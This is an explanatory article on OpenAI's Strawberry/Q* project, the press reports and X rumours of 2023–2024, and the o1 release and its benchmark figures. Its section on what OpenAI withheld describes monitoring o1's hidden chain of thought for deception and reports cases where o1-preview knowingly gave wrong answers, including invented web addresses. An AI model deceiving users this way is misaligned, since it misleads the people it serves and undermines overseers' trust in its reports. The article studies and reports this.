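# "Strawberry": OpenAI's code name for o1 and the hype of summer 2024

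## What the press reported about Q* and Strawberry before the release

Strawberry was OpenAI's code name for a project to build AI models that reason better. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had earlier called the project Q* (pronounced "Q star"). It released the result as o1, first in an early version called o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and then as the full model on 5 December. Strawberries also come up in two AI discussions unrelated to the project. People test chatbots by asking how many r's are in "strawberry", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has a thought problem about getting a powerful AI to duplicate a strawberry, cell for cell, without causing a catastrophe.

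A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. Post-training is further training that shapes the model's behaviour, using, for instance, people's ratings of its answers or examples of good and bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks.

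OpenAI would not discuss the project in detail, so most of what outsiders knew before September 2024 came from unnamed people who talked to reporters.

### Q* and the letter to the board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main backer, and Altman was reinstated by the following Tuesday night. The next day Reuters reported an apparent reason for the dismissal. Two people familiar with the matter said that several staff researchers had written to the board beforehand to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source also described a project called Q*, whose model could solve certain mathematical problems at grade-school level when given vast computing resources, and said some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough toward AGI.

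Reuters explained that reliable grade-school mathematics would imply better reasoning, because a mathematical problem has one right answer, whereas a language model picks likely words and may answer the same question differently each time. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had given that model's score on a standard set of grade-school word problems as 92% eight months earlier, so the difficulty of the problems is unlikely to have been what excited the researchers. Presumably they were excited by how the model got to the answers, which the source did not explain to Reuters. The Information, a subscription technology publication, came a little closer to an explanation. It reported on the same day that Q* could solve problems "that it hadn't seen before", as Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project* recounts.

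Reuters said it had not seen the letter, had received no reply from the researchers who wrote it, and could not verify what Q* could do.

Reuters also rewrote the story within hours. The first version called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman", and cited one source as saying that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees that the letter "precipitated" the board's actions. What appears to be the second version called them only "a key development", and reported only that Murati had mentioned Q* and said that a letter had gone to the board. A fuller version, *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), reports that OpenAI acknowledged the project and the letter in an internal message, again according to one person. All three versions listed the letter as one of several grievances the board had.

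Murati's message matters because it looked like confirmation from inside the company. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton told The Verge that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about and had not commented on their accuracy (*A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI*, 2023). If that is right, the confirmation was circular, since Reuters asked OpenAI about a letter, Murati warned employees about the coming story, and an employee passed the warning back to Reuters as an admission.

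A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received the letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who also said the board never received the letter and added that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. Two people told The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to mathematics, but they doubted that it was an alarming breakthrough. The main dispute was over the letter, since nearly every source accepted that the project existed.

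Most of the later evidence concerns why the board acted. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This conclusion calls for some caution because a committee of OpenAI's own board had hired the firm.

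Sworn testimony supports the same conclusion. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a board member in 2023, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), he sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, at their request, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a sudden discovery isn't needed to explain his grievance. He had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Part of the memo involves a colleague named Jakub, presumably Jakub Pachocki, who worked on Q*, but there Sutskever complained that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run.

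Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that the former director Helen Toner testified by video at the trial that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, describes one instance, in which Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved one. The story involves safety but not Q*, and the charge is that Altman misled the board.

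The case that Q* led to Altman's dismissal is therefore weak. It is also unclear whether the researchers' letter existed, since no copy has surfaced and the published accounts of the trial do not discuss it. Reuters's sources may have heard secondhand about Sutskever's memo, which did reach the directors in secret, and conflated it with researchers' worries about Q*. This is conjecture, but it would reconcile most of the accounts.

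### What people read into the name

Commentators had few details, so they guessed at what Q* was from its name. The most popular guess was that it combined two well-known methods, Q-learning and A* search.

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning. The program estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on. Textbooks write Q* for the values that go with the best possible play, and these satisfy the Bellman equation:

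Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the next actions a′, and E is the average over random outcomes. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move.

A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route through a network. For each point n, it adds the distance already covered, g(n), to an estimate of the distance remaining, h(n), and explores the point with the lowest total first. Combining A* with learned values would treat a half-written solution as a position and the next line of reasoning as a move, and the search would use those values to choose which half-written solutions to develop further. Several commentators compared this to game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which search in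 a broadly similar way.

In *The Q\* hypothesis*, Lambert (2023) guessed that Q\* used two techniques researchers had already published: "tree-of-thoughts" reasoning, in which a model branches into several possible next steps, and process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its ending. The computer scientist Mark Riedl likewise pointed out on X that academics had been exploring such ideas for months. This was informed guesswork about what the name referred to. Altman did not confirm it, but he called the affair an "unfortunate leak", which conceded that something had leaked.

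### Reuters on Strawberry, July 2024

The new name appeared on 12 July 2024, in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*. Reuters reporters had seen a copy of an internal OpenAI document in May, and a person familiar with the project explained parts of it. The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do but not how it worked, which the person said was a tightly kept secret even inside the company.

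OpenAI wanted Strawberry models to plan ahead well enough to navigate the internet on their own and carry out what the company called "deep research". It also wanted them to handle "long-horizon tasks", which require a long series of actions over an extended period. A "computer-using agent" (CUA), a program that can take actions on a computer, would help them browse and act on what they found. OpenAI also planned to test the models on the work of software and machine-learning engineers.

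Reuters could not date the document precisely or tell how close Strawberry was to release. It also could not find out what was in the "deep-research" dataset OpenAI was using for training, or how long an "extended period" might be. OpenAI's spokesperson replied with a general statement about research into reasoning and did not address Strawberry.

Press reports gave two clues about the method. One source said that Strawberry involved a special form of post-training, which revealed little beyond the stage of training that was new. A source also compared Strawberry to a Stanford technique called STaR.

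There was even less evidence of performance. Two people said that earlier in the year they had watched demonstrations of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*, answering science and mathematics questions that were beyond the commercial models of the time. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI showed staff a project with "human-like" reasoning at a meeting that same week, but Reuters could not determine whether it was Strawberry. A later version of the Reuters story, described on 15 July in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry project reportedly cracks over 90% of tough math contest problems* (2024), cited another source who said OpenAI had tested a model that scored above 90% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The original GPT-4 had scored about 53%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model that summer, 76.6%. Reuters could not confirm that the model was Strawberry, a caveat that The Decoder's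 headline omitted. The Decoder did warn that a high score means less if a model has memorised the problems.

### How STaR works

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", comes from a 2022 paper by Eric Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman. Language models often do better on hard questions when they write a chain of thought first, and they get better at writing one if they can train on good examples. But good examples are scarce. Plenty of problem sets come with the right answers, and few come with the reasoning written out. STaR has the model write the missing reasoning itself:

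1. The model sees a few worked examples, then attempts a large set of problems, writing its reasoning and an answer for each.
2. A program compares the answers with the known ones and keeps the reasoning that ended correctly.
3. For each failure, the model gets the right answer as a hint and tries again to write reasoning that leads to it. If it succeeds, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
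4. The researchers train the original model on everything kept.
5. The improved model attempts the problems afresh, and the cycle repeats until the gains stop.

Suppose the model is given two sums, 23 + 45 and 48 + 37. For the first, it writes "3 + 5 = 8, 2 + 4 = 6, so 68". This is correct, so the program keeps it. For the second, it writes "8 + 7 = 15, write 5; 4 + 3 = 7, so 75". This is wrong because the model didn't carry the 1, so the program discards it. The model then gets the hint that the answer is 85, and writes "8 + 7 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so 85". The program keeps this solution but removes the hint. After training on many such examples, the model is more likely to carry the 1 without a hint. It can then solve harder sums in the next round, and those solutions also become training material.

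The program checks only the answer, so it can let faulty reasoning into the training set. For example, if the model had forgotten to carry but also misadded 4 + 3 as 8, it would still have reached 85.

STaR is close to reinforcement learning, since it rewards right answers by making the reasoning behind them more likely. Goodman told Reuters that the method could in theory take language models past human-level intelligence, and called the prospect "both exciting and terrifying". His remark was widely repeated, but he had no connection with OpenAI and knew nothing about Strawberry, and the source who compared Strawberry to STaR had claimed only "similarities". The Decoder suggested that Q* might abbreviate Quiet-STaR, a successor to STaR, but the dates fit poorly, since researchers presented Quiet-STaR in March 2024, four months after the name Q* had leaked.

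### The Information on Strawberry and Orion, August 2024

On 27 August 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI was using Strawberry to generate training data for Orion, its next flagship language model, whose code name had not been public before. Citing a person with direct knowledge of the meetings, the publication also reported that Altman's team had demonstrated Strawberry to American national security officials that summer. It linked the project in passing to a picture of strawberries that Altman had posted earlier in the month.

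A longer article on the same day reported that Strawberry could solve unfamiliar mathematical problems and had been trained in programming, and that OpenAI employees had shown colleagues it could do Connections, a word puzzle in The New York Times. Given extra time to "think", it could also answer more open-ended questions, such as those about marketing strategy. Engineers call the computation a model uses to answer a question test-time compute, and this was the first report to describe it as central to the project. A chatbot based on Strawberry might therefore answer more slowly.

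Two people who had been involved said researchers hoped to launch Strawberry in a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, as soon as that autumn. The chatbot would use a distillation, a smaller and simpler model derived from the full one, while the full version kept producing data for Orion. The reporters could not tell whether the smaller version would be good enough to launch that year. The article also quoted Alex Graveley, the head of another AI company, who imagined "a model without hallucinations" (invented facts). Graveley was describing what better training data might do for a future model, but readers could easily take the quote as a description of Strawberry.

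### Four names

By the end of August, many readers were confusing the names Q*, Strawberry, Orion and GPT-5. Strawberry and Orion were both unreleased OpenAI models reported in the same article, and Strawberry was supposed to help train Orion. Many people expected OpenAI's next big release to be called GPT-5, so they attached that name to whichever project was in the news. Neither Reuters nor The Information had called Strawberry GPT-5.

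| Name | What it referred to |
|---|---|
| Q* | The reasoning project under the name that leaked in November 2023, and in some accounts the early mathematics model at its root |
| Strawberry | The same project under the name reported in July 2024; OpenAI released the result as o1 |
| Orion | A separate, larger language model, for which Strawberry was to produce training data; OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 |
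| GPT-5 | The expected name for the successor to GPT-4; OpenAI eventually gave it to a model released in August 2025 |

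## The August 2024 rumours on X

In August 2024 the talk about Strawberry moved to X (formerly Twitter), where reported facts mixed with jokes, guesses and inventions. Four terms help to distinguish these. A leak is information that someone with inside access reveals although the organisation wants to keep it private. A tease is a deliberate hint by the organisation or its staff about something to come. A hoax is a claim by someone who pretends to have inside knowledge. Fan speculation is guesswork by outsiders based on public information. The July Reuters report was a leak, but the main events on X in August were not leaks.

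### The garden photograph

On 7 August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in planters, captioned "i love summer in the garden". By 14 August the post had 6.5 million views, according to the newsletter ArtSmart. Reuters had revealed the code name less than four weeks earlier, and Altman ran OpenAI, so the photograph was almost certainly a tease.

VentureBeat reported the same day that the picture was "fairly innocuous" but had made Altman's followers giddy. One rumour account asked, "What other clues do we need?" Bindu Reddy, the head of the AI company Abacus AI, called the picture a reference to Project Strawberry, which was a reasonable guess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI could be about to drop Project Strawberry in huge ChatGPT upgrade* (2024) counted four strawberries and took the number as a hint of a new version of GPT-4. This was fan speculation, and weak evidence even by that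 standard, since five strawberries could just as easily have been taken as a hint of GPT-5.

Staff changes at OpenAI that week also cast doubt on the rumours. Co-founder John Schulman had left for a rival, Anthropic, and president Greg Brockman had begun a long leave. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Departures and the “Strawberry” Mystery* quotes the AI researcher Benjamin De Kraker, who asked why prominent people kept leaving if OpenAI was on the verge of AGI.

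### The model in the Chatbot Arena

A new model called "anonymous-chatbot", which seemed to be a second clue, had also appeared on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena by 7 August. Visitors to this website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and AI companies often test unreleased models there. When asked what it was, the new model answered that it belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and early users thought it reasoned better than GPT-4o. A "gpt2-chatbot" had appeared on the site in much the same way before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. On 8 August, Cheung (2024), in *Mystery AI model sparks Q\*, rumors*, linked the photograph to the new model and asked whether this was the launch of Q*.

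LMSYS announced on 14 August that the model was an update to GPT-4o, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported. After more than 11,000 votes, it was in first place with 1,314 points, 17 ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means voters should prefer the leader in about 52% of direct comparisons, a modest improvement.

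OpenAI had also put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT the week before without announcing it. Beebom's *ChatGPT Got a Secret Update Last Week* describes users who noticed that ChatGPT now worked through problems in several steps, and raises the possibility that Strawberry was already running inside it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, complained in *AI #77* that OpenAI took a week even to admit that it had changed versions. The Arena test was routine and the link to Strawberry was fan speculation, but a one-line announcement from OpenAI could have ended the speculation days earlier.

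### The anonymous account

The account @iruletheworldmo became active on 3 August and had more than 14,000 followers within a week, according to TechBriefly (2024). Its display name was three strawberry emojis, and its profile picture showed Joaquin Phoenix in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Minutes after Altman posted his photograph, the account announced that "altman's strawberry is the key", that readers were about to "taste agi", and that the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology improves itself beyond human control, had arrived. It added, "Tonight, we evolve." John Herrman collected these posts in *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, published in New York magazine's Intelligencer.

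When the account welcomed its readers to "level two" and asked, "how do you feel?", Altman replied, "amazing tbh" ("to be honest"). Level two comes from OpenAI's five-level scale for tracking progress toward AGI. Chatbots are level one, and "reasoners", which can solve problems about as well as people, are level two.

Altman posted the photograph about ten hours before his reply, according to the time stamps in Everyday AI's *GPT-5?*, which are 3:29 p.m. on 7 August for the photograph and 1:26 a.m. on 8 August for the reply. Tom's Guide reported the reverse order, which would make it look as though he had taken up the account's theme.

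Many people took Altman's teasing reply as a sign that the account had inside information, though it could have meant very little, since "amazing" is an ordinary answer to "how do you feel?" Blaze Media's *Tech’s most mysterious and controversial new account followed me on X* attributed the reply to the account's "seemingly acute insider knowledge". But the press had reported both the code name and the five levels in July, so the exchange didn't require such knowledge. Some people even suspected that the account was itself an unreleased AI. Paul Roetzer, the head of the Marketing AI Institute, guessed that it was "some form of AI" with a human involved.

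The account also made claims that readers could check. *Allegedly GPT-5 Is Launching Tomorrow* (2024), a sceptical blog post from the day before the supposed launch, lists several.

| Date of the claim | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | AGI and the singularity were arriving that night | OpenAI released nothing of the kind |
| Before 14 August | "sus-column-r", another unnamed model in the Arena, was a tiny OpenAI model | It was Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI |
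| A few days before 14 August | OpenAI's next release would not quite be GPT-5 | True, but the account soon contradicted it |
| By 14 August | GPT-5 would launch on Thursday 15 August; the account also mentioned an initial price of $1,000 a month | No launch; GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, free to consumers |

OpenAI had no finished GPT-5 to launch that August. According to Wikipedia's article *GPT-5*, The Information later reported that OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2024 developing Orion, the model it meant to call GPT-5, and that Orion proved disappointing.

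An account that predicts both GPT-5 and something other than GPT-5 will be right once, and its followers may remember only the correct prediction. The same problem had come up with an earlier rumour account, Jimmy Apples, the source of a claim that OpenAI had already achieved AGI internally. Jorterder judged the account's owner "a credible insider" in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*. A commenter objected that the owner deleted old posts every few months, so nobody could check the record, and compared this to a trick that sports fans use on Twitter, presumably posting many forecasts and deleting the wrong ones.

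The X account @iruletheworldmo is best classed as a hoax, because it gave a launch date and a price, which are hard to recognise as satire, and encouraged the idea that an insider was behind it. DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* (2024) called it a kind of meme or satire account, and many of its posts may have been jokes. After the launch date passed, the Reddit forum r/singularity banned mention of the account.

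### Lily Ashwood

On the evening of 15 August, with GPT-5 still unreleased, enthusiasts met in an X Space, a live audio chat that anyone on the network can join. A woman using the name Lily Ashwood answered questions on many subjects fluently and avoided a few, and some listeners began to suspect that she was GPT-5.

The idea that Ashwood was an AI was not absurd, because OpenAI had developed a voice mode that could hold a conversation in real time and had delayed its wider release. The listeners tested the idea by giving her typical chatbot prompts. When they asked for three ways to reduce one's carbon footprint, she immediately listed three, with an insult in the middle. When they asked whether an AI should decide who gets a job on the basis of social media posts, she said no, "because my algorithms are not that refined". She also called herself "the most sophisticated chatbot". A person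 who was joking could have said all of this, so the test could not distinguish a chatbot from a human pretending to be one.

Listeners also saw a clue in her name, which contains the letters I, L, Y and A in a row, because Ilya Sutskever had recently left OpenAI. Someone heard "suspicious noise-gating" in the audio, although ordinary microphone software also cuts out background noise. Even Pliny the Liberator, a user well known for getting AI models to break their rules, briefly thought she might be an AI.

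Ashwood was human. She posted a video of herself making fun of the episode, which a few observers took as further proof that she was an AI. The episode was mainly fan speculation, though @iruletheworldmo and Ashwood's jokes encouraged it.

### How Marie Haynes was taken in

Marie Haynes, a search-engine consultant who also writes about AI, published an account of that fortnight while she was still partly convinced. She added corrections on 17 August.

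She first thought the account's posts were "crazy talk", but Altman's reply made her reconsider. She reasoned that it would be irresponsible for the head of OpenAI to encourage a troll, so perhaps the account was not one. She did not consider that Altman might be joking. The account then followed her and recommended her to its followers, which flattered her but was not evidence that the account was genuine.

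She then heard that the account's strawberry pictures might contain hidden messages. She ran some through an online tool for finding concealed data, and the results listed a "PGP secret key", a kind of file used in encryption. This alarmed her, but such tools compare an image's data with the opening bytes of known file types, and short matches often occur by chance, even in ordinary pictures.

When GPT-5 failed to appear on 15 August, she briefly concluded that the account was a fraud. Then she wrote "Or wait. Perhaps it did," and counted the prediction as correct because Ashwood had turned up that day. The same day, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities published a paper on "personhood credentials", which would let users prove digitally that they are real people without revealing who they are. To Haynes, "suddenly everything made sense". But proposing a way to tell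 people from AIs online doesn't imply that the researchers had secretly released an AI into an audio chat.

On 17 August she wrote that the whole affair appeared to be "a grift" that had made her question her sanity. She still suggested that it might be a publicity stunt for Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Altman that scans people's irises to verify that they are human. Then she suggested that it might be a campaign to discredit Worldcoin. The events fit both explanations, so they are not much evidence for either.

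Haynes deserves credit for leaving the post up. Her mistakes were easy to make because each clue was compatible with what she suspected. She rarely asked how likely each clue would be if the account had no inside information.

### Herrman's argument

Herrman told these stories in New York magazine in late August to make a case about OpenAI as well as its fans. The argument has five premises:

1. OpenAI makes broad claims that human-level AI is close.
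2. It keeps its actual plans for products secret.
3. Its employees, some of them minor celebrities among enthusiasts, post cryptic hints.
4. The gaps between big models are growing, so the promised change keeps failing to arrive.
5. Excitement about bigger models helps OpenAI, especially with investors who are becoming sceptical.

Herrman concludes from the first four that enthusiasts have high expectations and little information, a "speculative void" that fills with "paranoia, fear, and a little bit of fraud". The fifth explains why OpenAI has little reason to change.

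The events of August fit the second and third premises well. OpenAI didn't explain its own GPT-4o update for a week, and its chief executive posted the photograph and answered the account. The fourth premise is roughly right, though Herrman says GPT-4 was approaching two years old, when it was about 17 months old. Herrman supports the fifth by reasoning about what investors want to hear, but doesn't show that the rumours affected any of them.

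Altman's two-word reply is harder to defend than his photograph of fruit. It is fair to call the photograph harmless, since it made no false statement, but the reply encouraged an account that had already told its readers AGI was arriving that night. Haynes describes how the reply made the account more credible.

Herrman reports that some OpenAI employees also asked people, in effect, to calm down. Their posts make a coordinated publicity campaign less likely, but his argument doesn't depend on one. It depends only on the company benefiting from hints while withholding the facts, and the employees' requests for calm didn't reveal those facts.

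The best reply to Herrman is that Strawberry was real. His column also ran in print, as *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad* (2024), in the magazine's issue of 9–22 September, and OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. The people who read Altman's photograph as a tease for Strawberry were therefore right, and the product was nearly ready when he posted it. But Herrman had explicitly set aside the question of what OpenAI was about to release, and the release of o1-preview doesn't support the claims about GPT-5 on 15 August or about Ashwood.

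The rumours that benefited OpenAI may also have harmed others. Mowshowitz compared rumours of AGI to the boy who cried wolf. Each false alarm makes the next one less informative, but it is little evidence of whether wolves exist. If AGI does arrive, people will be less able to recognise true reports of it.

Business Insider's *The Sam Altman stans are having a meltdown. This sounds familiar* (2024) answered Herrman's column with a comparison to pop-music fandom. Fans of Beyoncé or One Direction also build elaborate theories from tiny clues, follow pseudonymous accounts that seem to know more, and get excited when the star responds. The comparison explains why many people were enjoying themselves, which Herrman's argument leaves out. McCullough (2024) told listeners of the podcast *Techmeme Ride Home* that, by 28 August, people in AI circles had been putting strawberries in their profiles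 and holding audio chats about them.

The comparison fits Haynes's fear less well. He expected AGI to put millions of people out of work, and few fans expect that of a new album. This seems to be why the article ends by describing believers who wait for coded messages from inside powerful institutions about something called Q. This is a clear allusion to QAnon, the American conspiracy theory built around an anonymous poster known as "Q".

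### Later episodes

A similar pattern appeared in January 2025, when rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, following teasing posts from its staff. Altman had joined in during August 2024, but this time he stepped in to calm the "hype", as Nolan (2025) reported on 20 January in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.

This episode came less than seven weeks after OpenAI released the full o1, which suggests that a craze can start without a long wait between models. Hints from OpenAI employees may matter more. Herrman's fourth premise therefore explains why these rumours start less well than the third does.

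False predictions about GPT-5 had circulated for years. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* (2025), the AI critic Gary Marcus recalled that they had failed so often that he wrote a post in 2024 just to mock them. As the launch approached, a Tom's Guide live blog noted that people were already treating the model as a technological revolution, although OpenAI had published no specifications. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, a year to the day after the garden photograph. *Here's everything in GPT-5 that's new and different* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported that the company called it its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet". Altman described it as "a PhD-level expert in any area you need".

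Users soon posted examples of elementary mistakes, such as miscounting the b's in "blueberry", according to the newsletter Data Phoenix. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 8% after the launch, then recovered to 24%, according to Cointelegraph's *Everybody hates GPT-5, AI shows social media can’t be fixed*. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that GPT-5 put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks and continued the steady improvement of language models, but was not really a step change.

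GPT-5 was a good model that disappointed people. Altman's own description, which promised an expert in every field, was enough to raise expectations this time without an anonymous account. That promise was also easier to test than anything implied by a photograph of strawberries, because anyone could open ChatGPT and ask it to count letters.

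## OpenAI o1 compared with the reports and the rumours

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper model, o1-mini. It also published test results for the full o1, which it did not release until December.

o1-preview was slower than GPT-4o, and at first it could not browse the web or accept files and images, as Metz (2024) reported that day. Thompson (2024) gives its price to developers as $60 per million output tokens, four times that of GPT-4o, and OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning as well as the answer. An OpenAI help page, which OODA Loop quotes, still recommended GPT-4o for most prompts.

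### How o1 worked

For years, people had been getting ordinary language models to write a chain of thought, often just by asking. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to make the chains longer and more useful. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to break hard steps into easier ones, correct its own mistakes and try another approach when it got stuck.

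The post also included two charts of accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning, and it rose again with test-time compute. The charts plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so the relationship was roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b × log(compute)

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points, so the gains are steady but get more and more expensive. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize (2024), which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, pointed out that brute-force search produces similar curves. A rising line therefore doesn't show that a model is searching cleverly.

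Still, there was a lot of room to spend more on each query. A ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in a later lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026). Companies had mostly improved their models through bigger training runs, and o1 gave them a second way.

Brown, who had built poker programs before joining OpenAI, had a simple account of which problems benefit from extra thinking. A Sudoku is hard to solve but its solution is easy to check, so someone with enough time can keep trying until one works. Extra time won't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. Mathematics and programming are more like Sudoku, which is probably why o1 improved most in those subjects.

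### What OpenAI withheld

Users could not read o1's chain of thought. ChatGPT showed them a summary written by a model.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought mainly so that it could monitor the model. A chain of thought might reveal that a model is trying to manipulate someone, but only if training hasn't taught the model to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the chain to follow its policies, which meant that the chain might contain material the company didn't want customers to see. The post also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage".

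The monitoring argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why independent researchers couldn't see the chains either. Competition explains that better, since a rival could have used the chains as training data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown compared hiding the chains to keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, and said he didn't think the decision had been contentious.

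In the o1 system card, a safety report, OpenAI (2024) described using GPT-4o to look for signs of deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers and the reasoning behind them. GPT-4o flagged 0.8%, and in about half of those the chain of thought contained evidence that the model had knowingly given a wrong answer. In one case, a user wanted more references for brownie recipes. The model's reasoning included a statement that it could not retrieve real web addresses, but it then supplied invented ones. The user could not see that reasoning and would have had to click on the links to find out they were fake.

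OpenAI also did not disclose how it scored the chains of thought, which problems it used in training or how much computing power the training took. ARC Prize guessed that programs checked the answers in mathematics and code, while people judged less formal work. On launch day, the researcher Jason Rute wrote that the approach resembled methods that already worked for proving theorems by computer. His comment is part of a discussion archived as van Doorn, Topaz and Rute's *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024).

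All this is consistent with the comparison to STaR, in which a model also learns from its own successful reasoning. But STaR is only one way to do that, and OpenAI has not said whether it used STaR's specific steps to train o1.

### What the developers said later

Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team teaching models to solve high-school competition problems, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. He told Sequoia Capital that the team had built several specialised mathematics systems before a model trained with the new method outscored them all.

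The model's reasoning also looked different. When it got stuck, it would write something like "Wait, this is wrong" and go back. Lightman had doubted he would ever see this from a program that produces text one token at a time.

Brown said the researchers had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack and correct itself. When they let it think for longer, at first as a baseline, these abilities appeared almost by themselves. He also said much of the earlier research had failed and the way forward had never been clear. This makes it less likely that Q* was already a finished breakthrough in November 2023.

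These accounts also count against the popular guess that Q* meant Q-learning plus A* search. Brown contrasted o1 with AlphaGo, whose separate search procedure suited Go but not poker, and said o1's way of thinking longer was much more general. The backtracking he and Lightman described happens in the text the model writes. OpenAI could still have used a search method in training, so the guess may still be right.

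The code name seems to have had no technical meaning. As far as Lightman could tell, someone needed a name, and a person in the room was eating a box of strawberries.

### The launch figures

OpenAI announced that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces, placed among the top 500 American students on AIME, and beat PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. All three results came from the full o1, which the public could not use. OpenAI had generally tested it at the highest test-time compute setting.

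| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one sample per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, one sample per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH, one sample per problem | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

These figures come from the appendix to OpenAI's post. The main text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% and doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had also published a higher MATH score for GPT-4o, 76.6%, that spring, so the test conditions had presumably changed.

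OpenAI based its "top 500" claim about the AIME on an even more generous method. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems. A majority vote, which takes the most common answer from 64 attempts, helps when the model's mistakes are scattered but not when it usually makes the same mistake. For the score behind the claim, 13.9 out of 15 (93%), o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a learned scoring function chose among them. Even a rare correct answer can then be chosen if the scoring function ranks it highest.

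A similar gap appeared in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It ranked in the 49th percentile with the 50 submissions per problem that contestants were allowed, and scored above the gold-medal threshold with 10,000.

The GPQA result needed fewer qualifications. The experts OpenAI recruited scored just under 70%, and o1-preview beat them with a single attempt per question. With majority voting, it matched the full o1 at 78%. But the questions had definite answers, and OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in every respect.

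o1-preview was a large improvement on GPT-4o by any of these measures. But someone who read the announcement and then opened ChatGPT got a model that solved fewer than half of the AIME problems on its first attempt.

### Where o1 did less well

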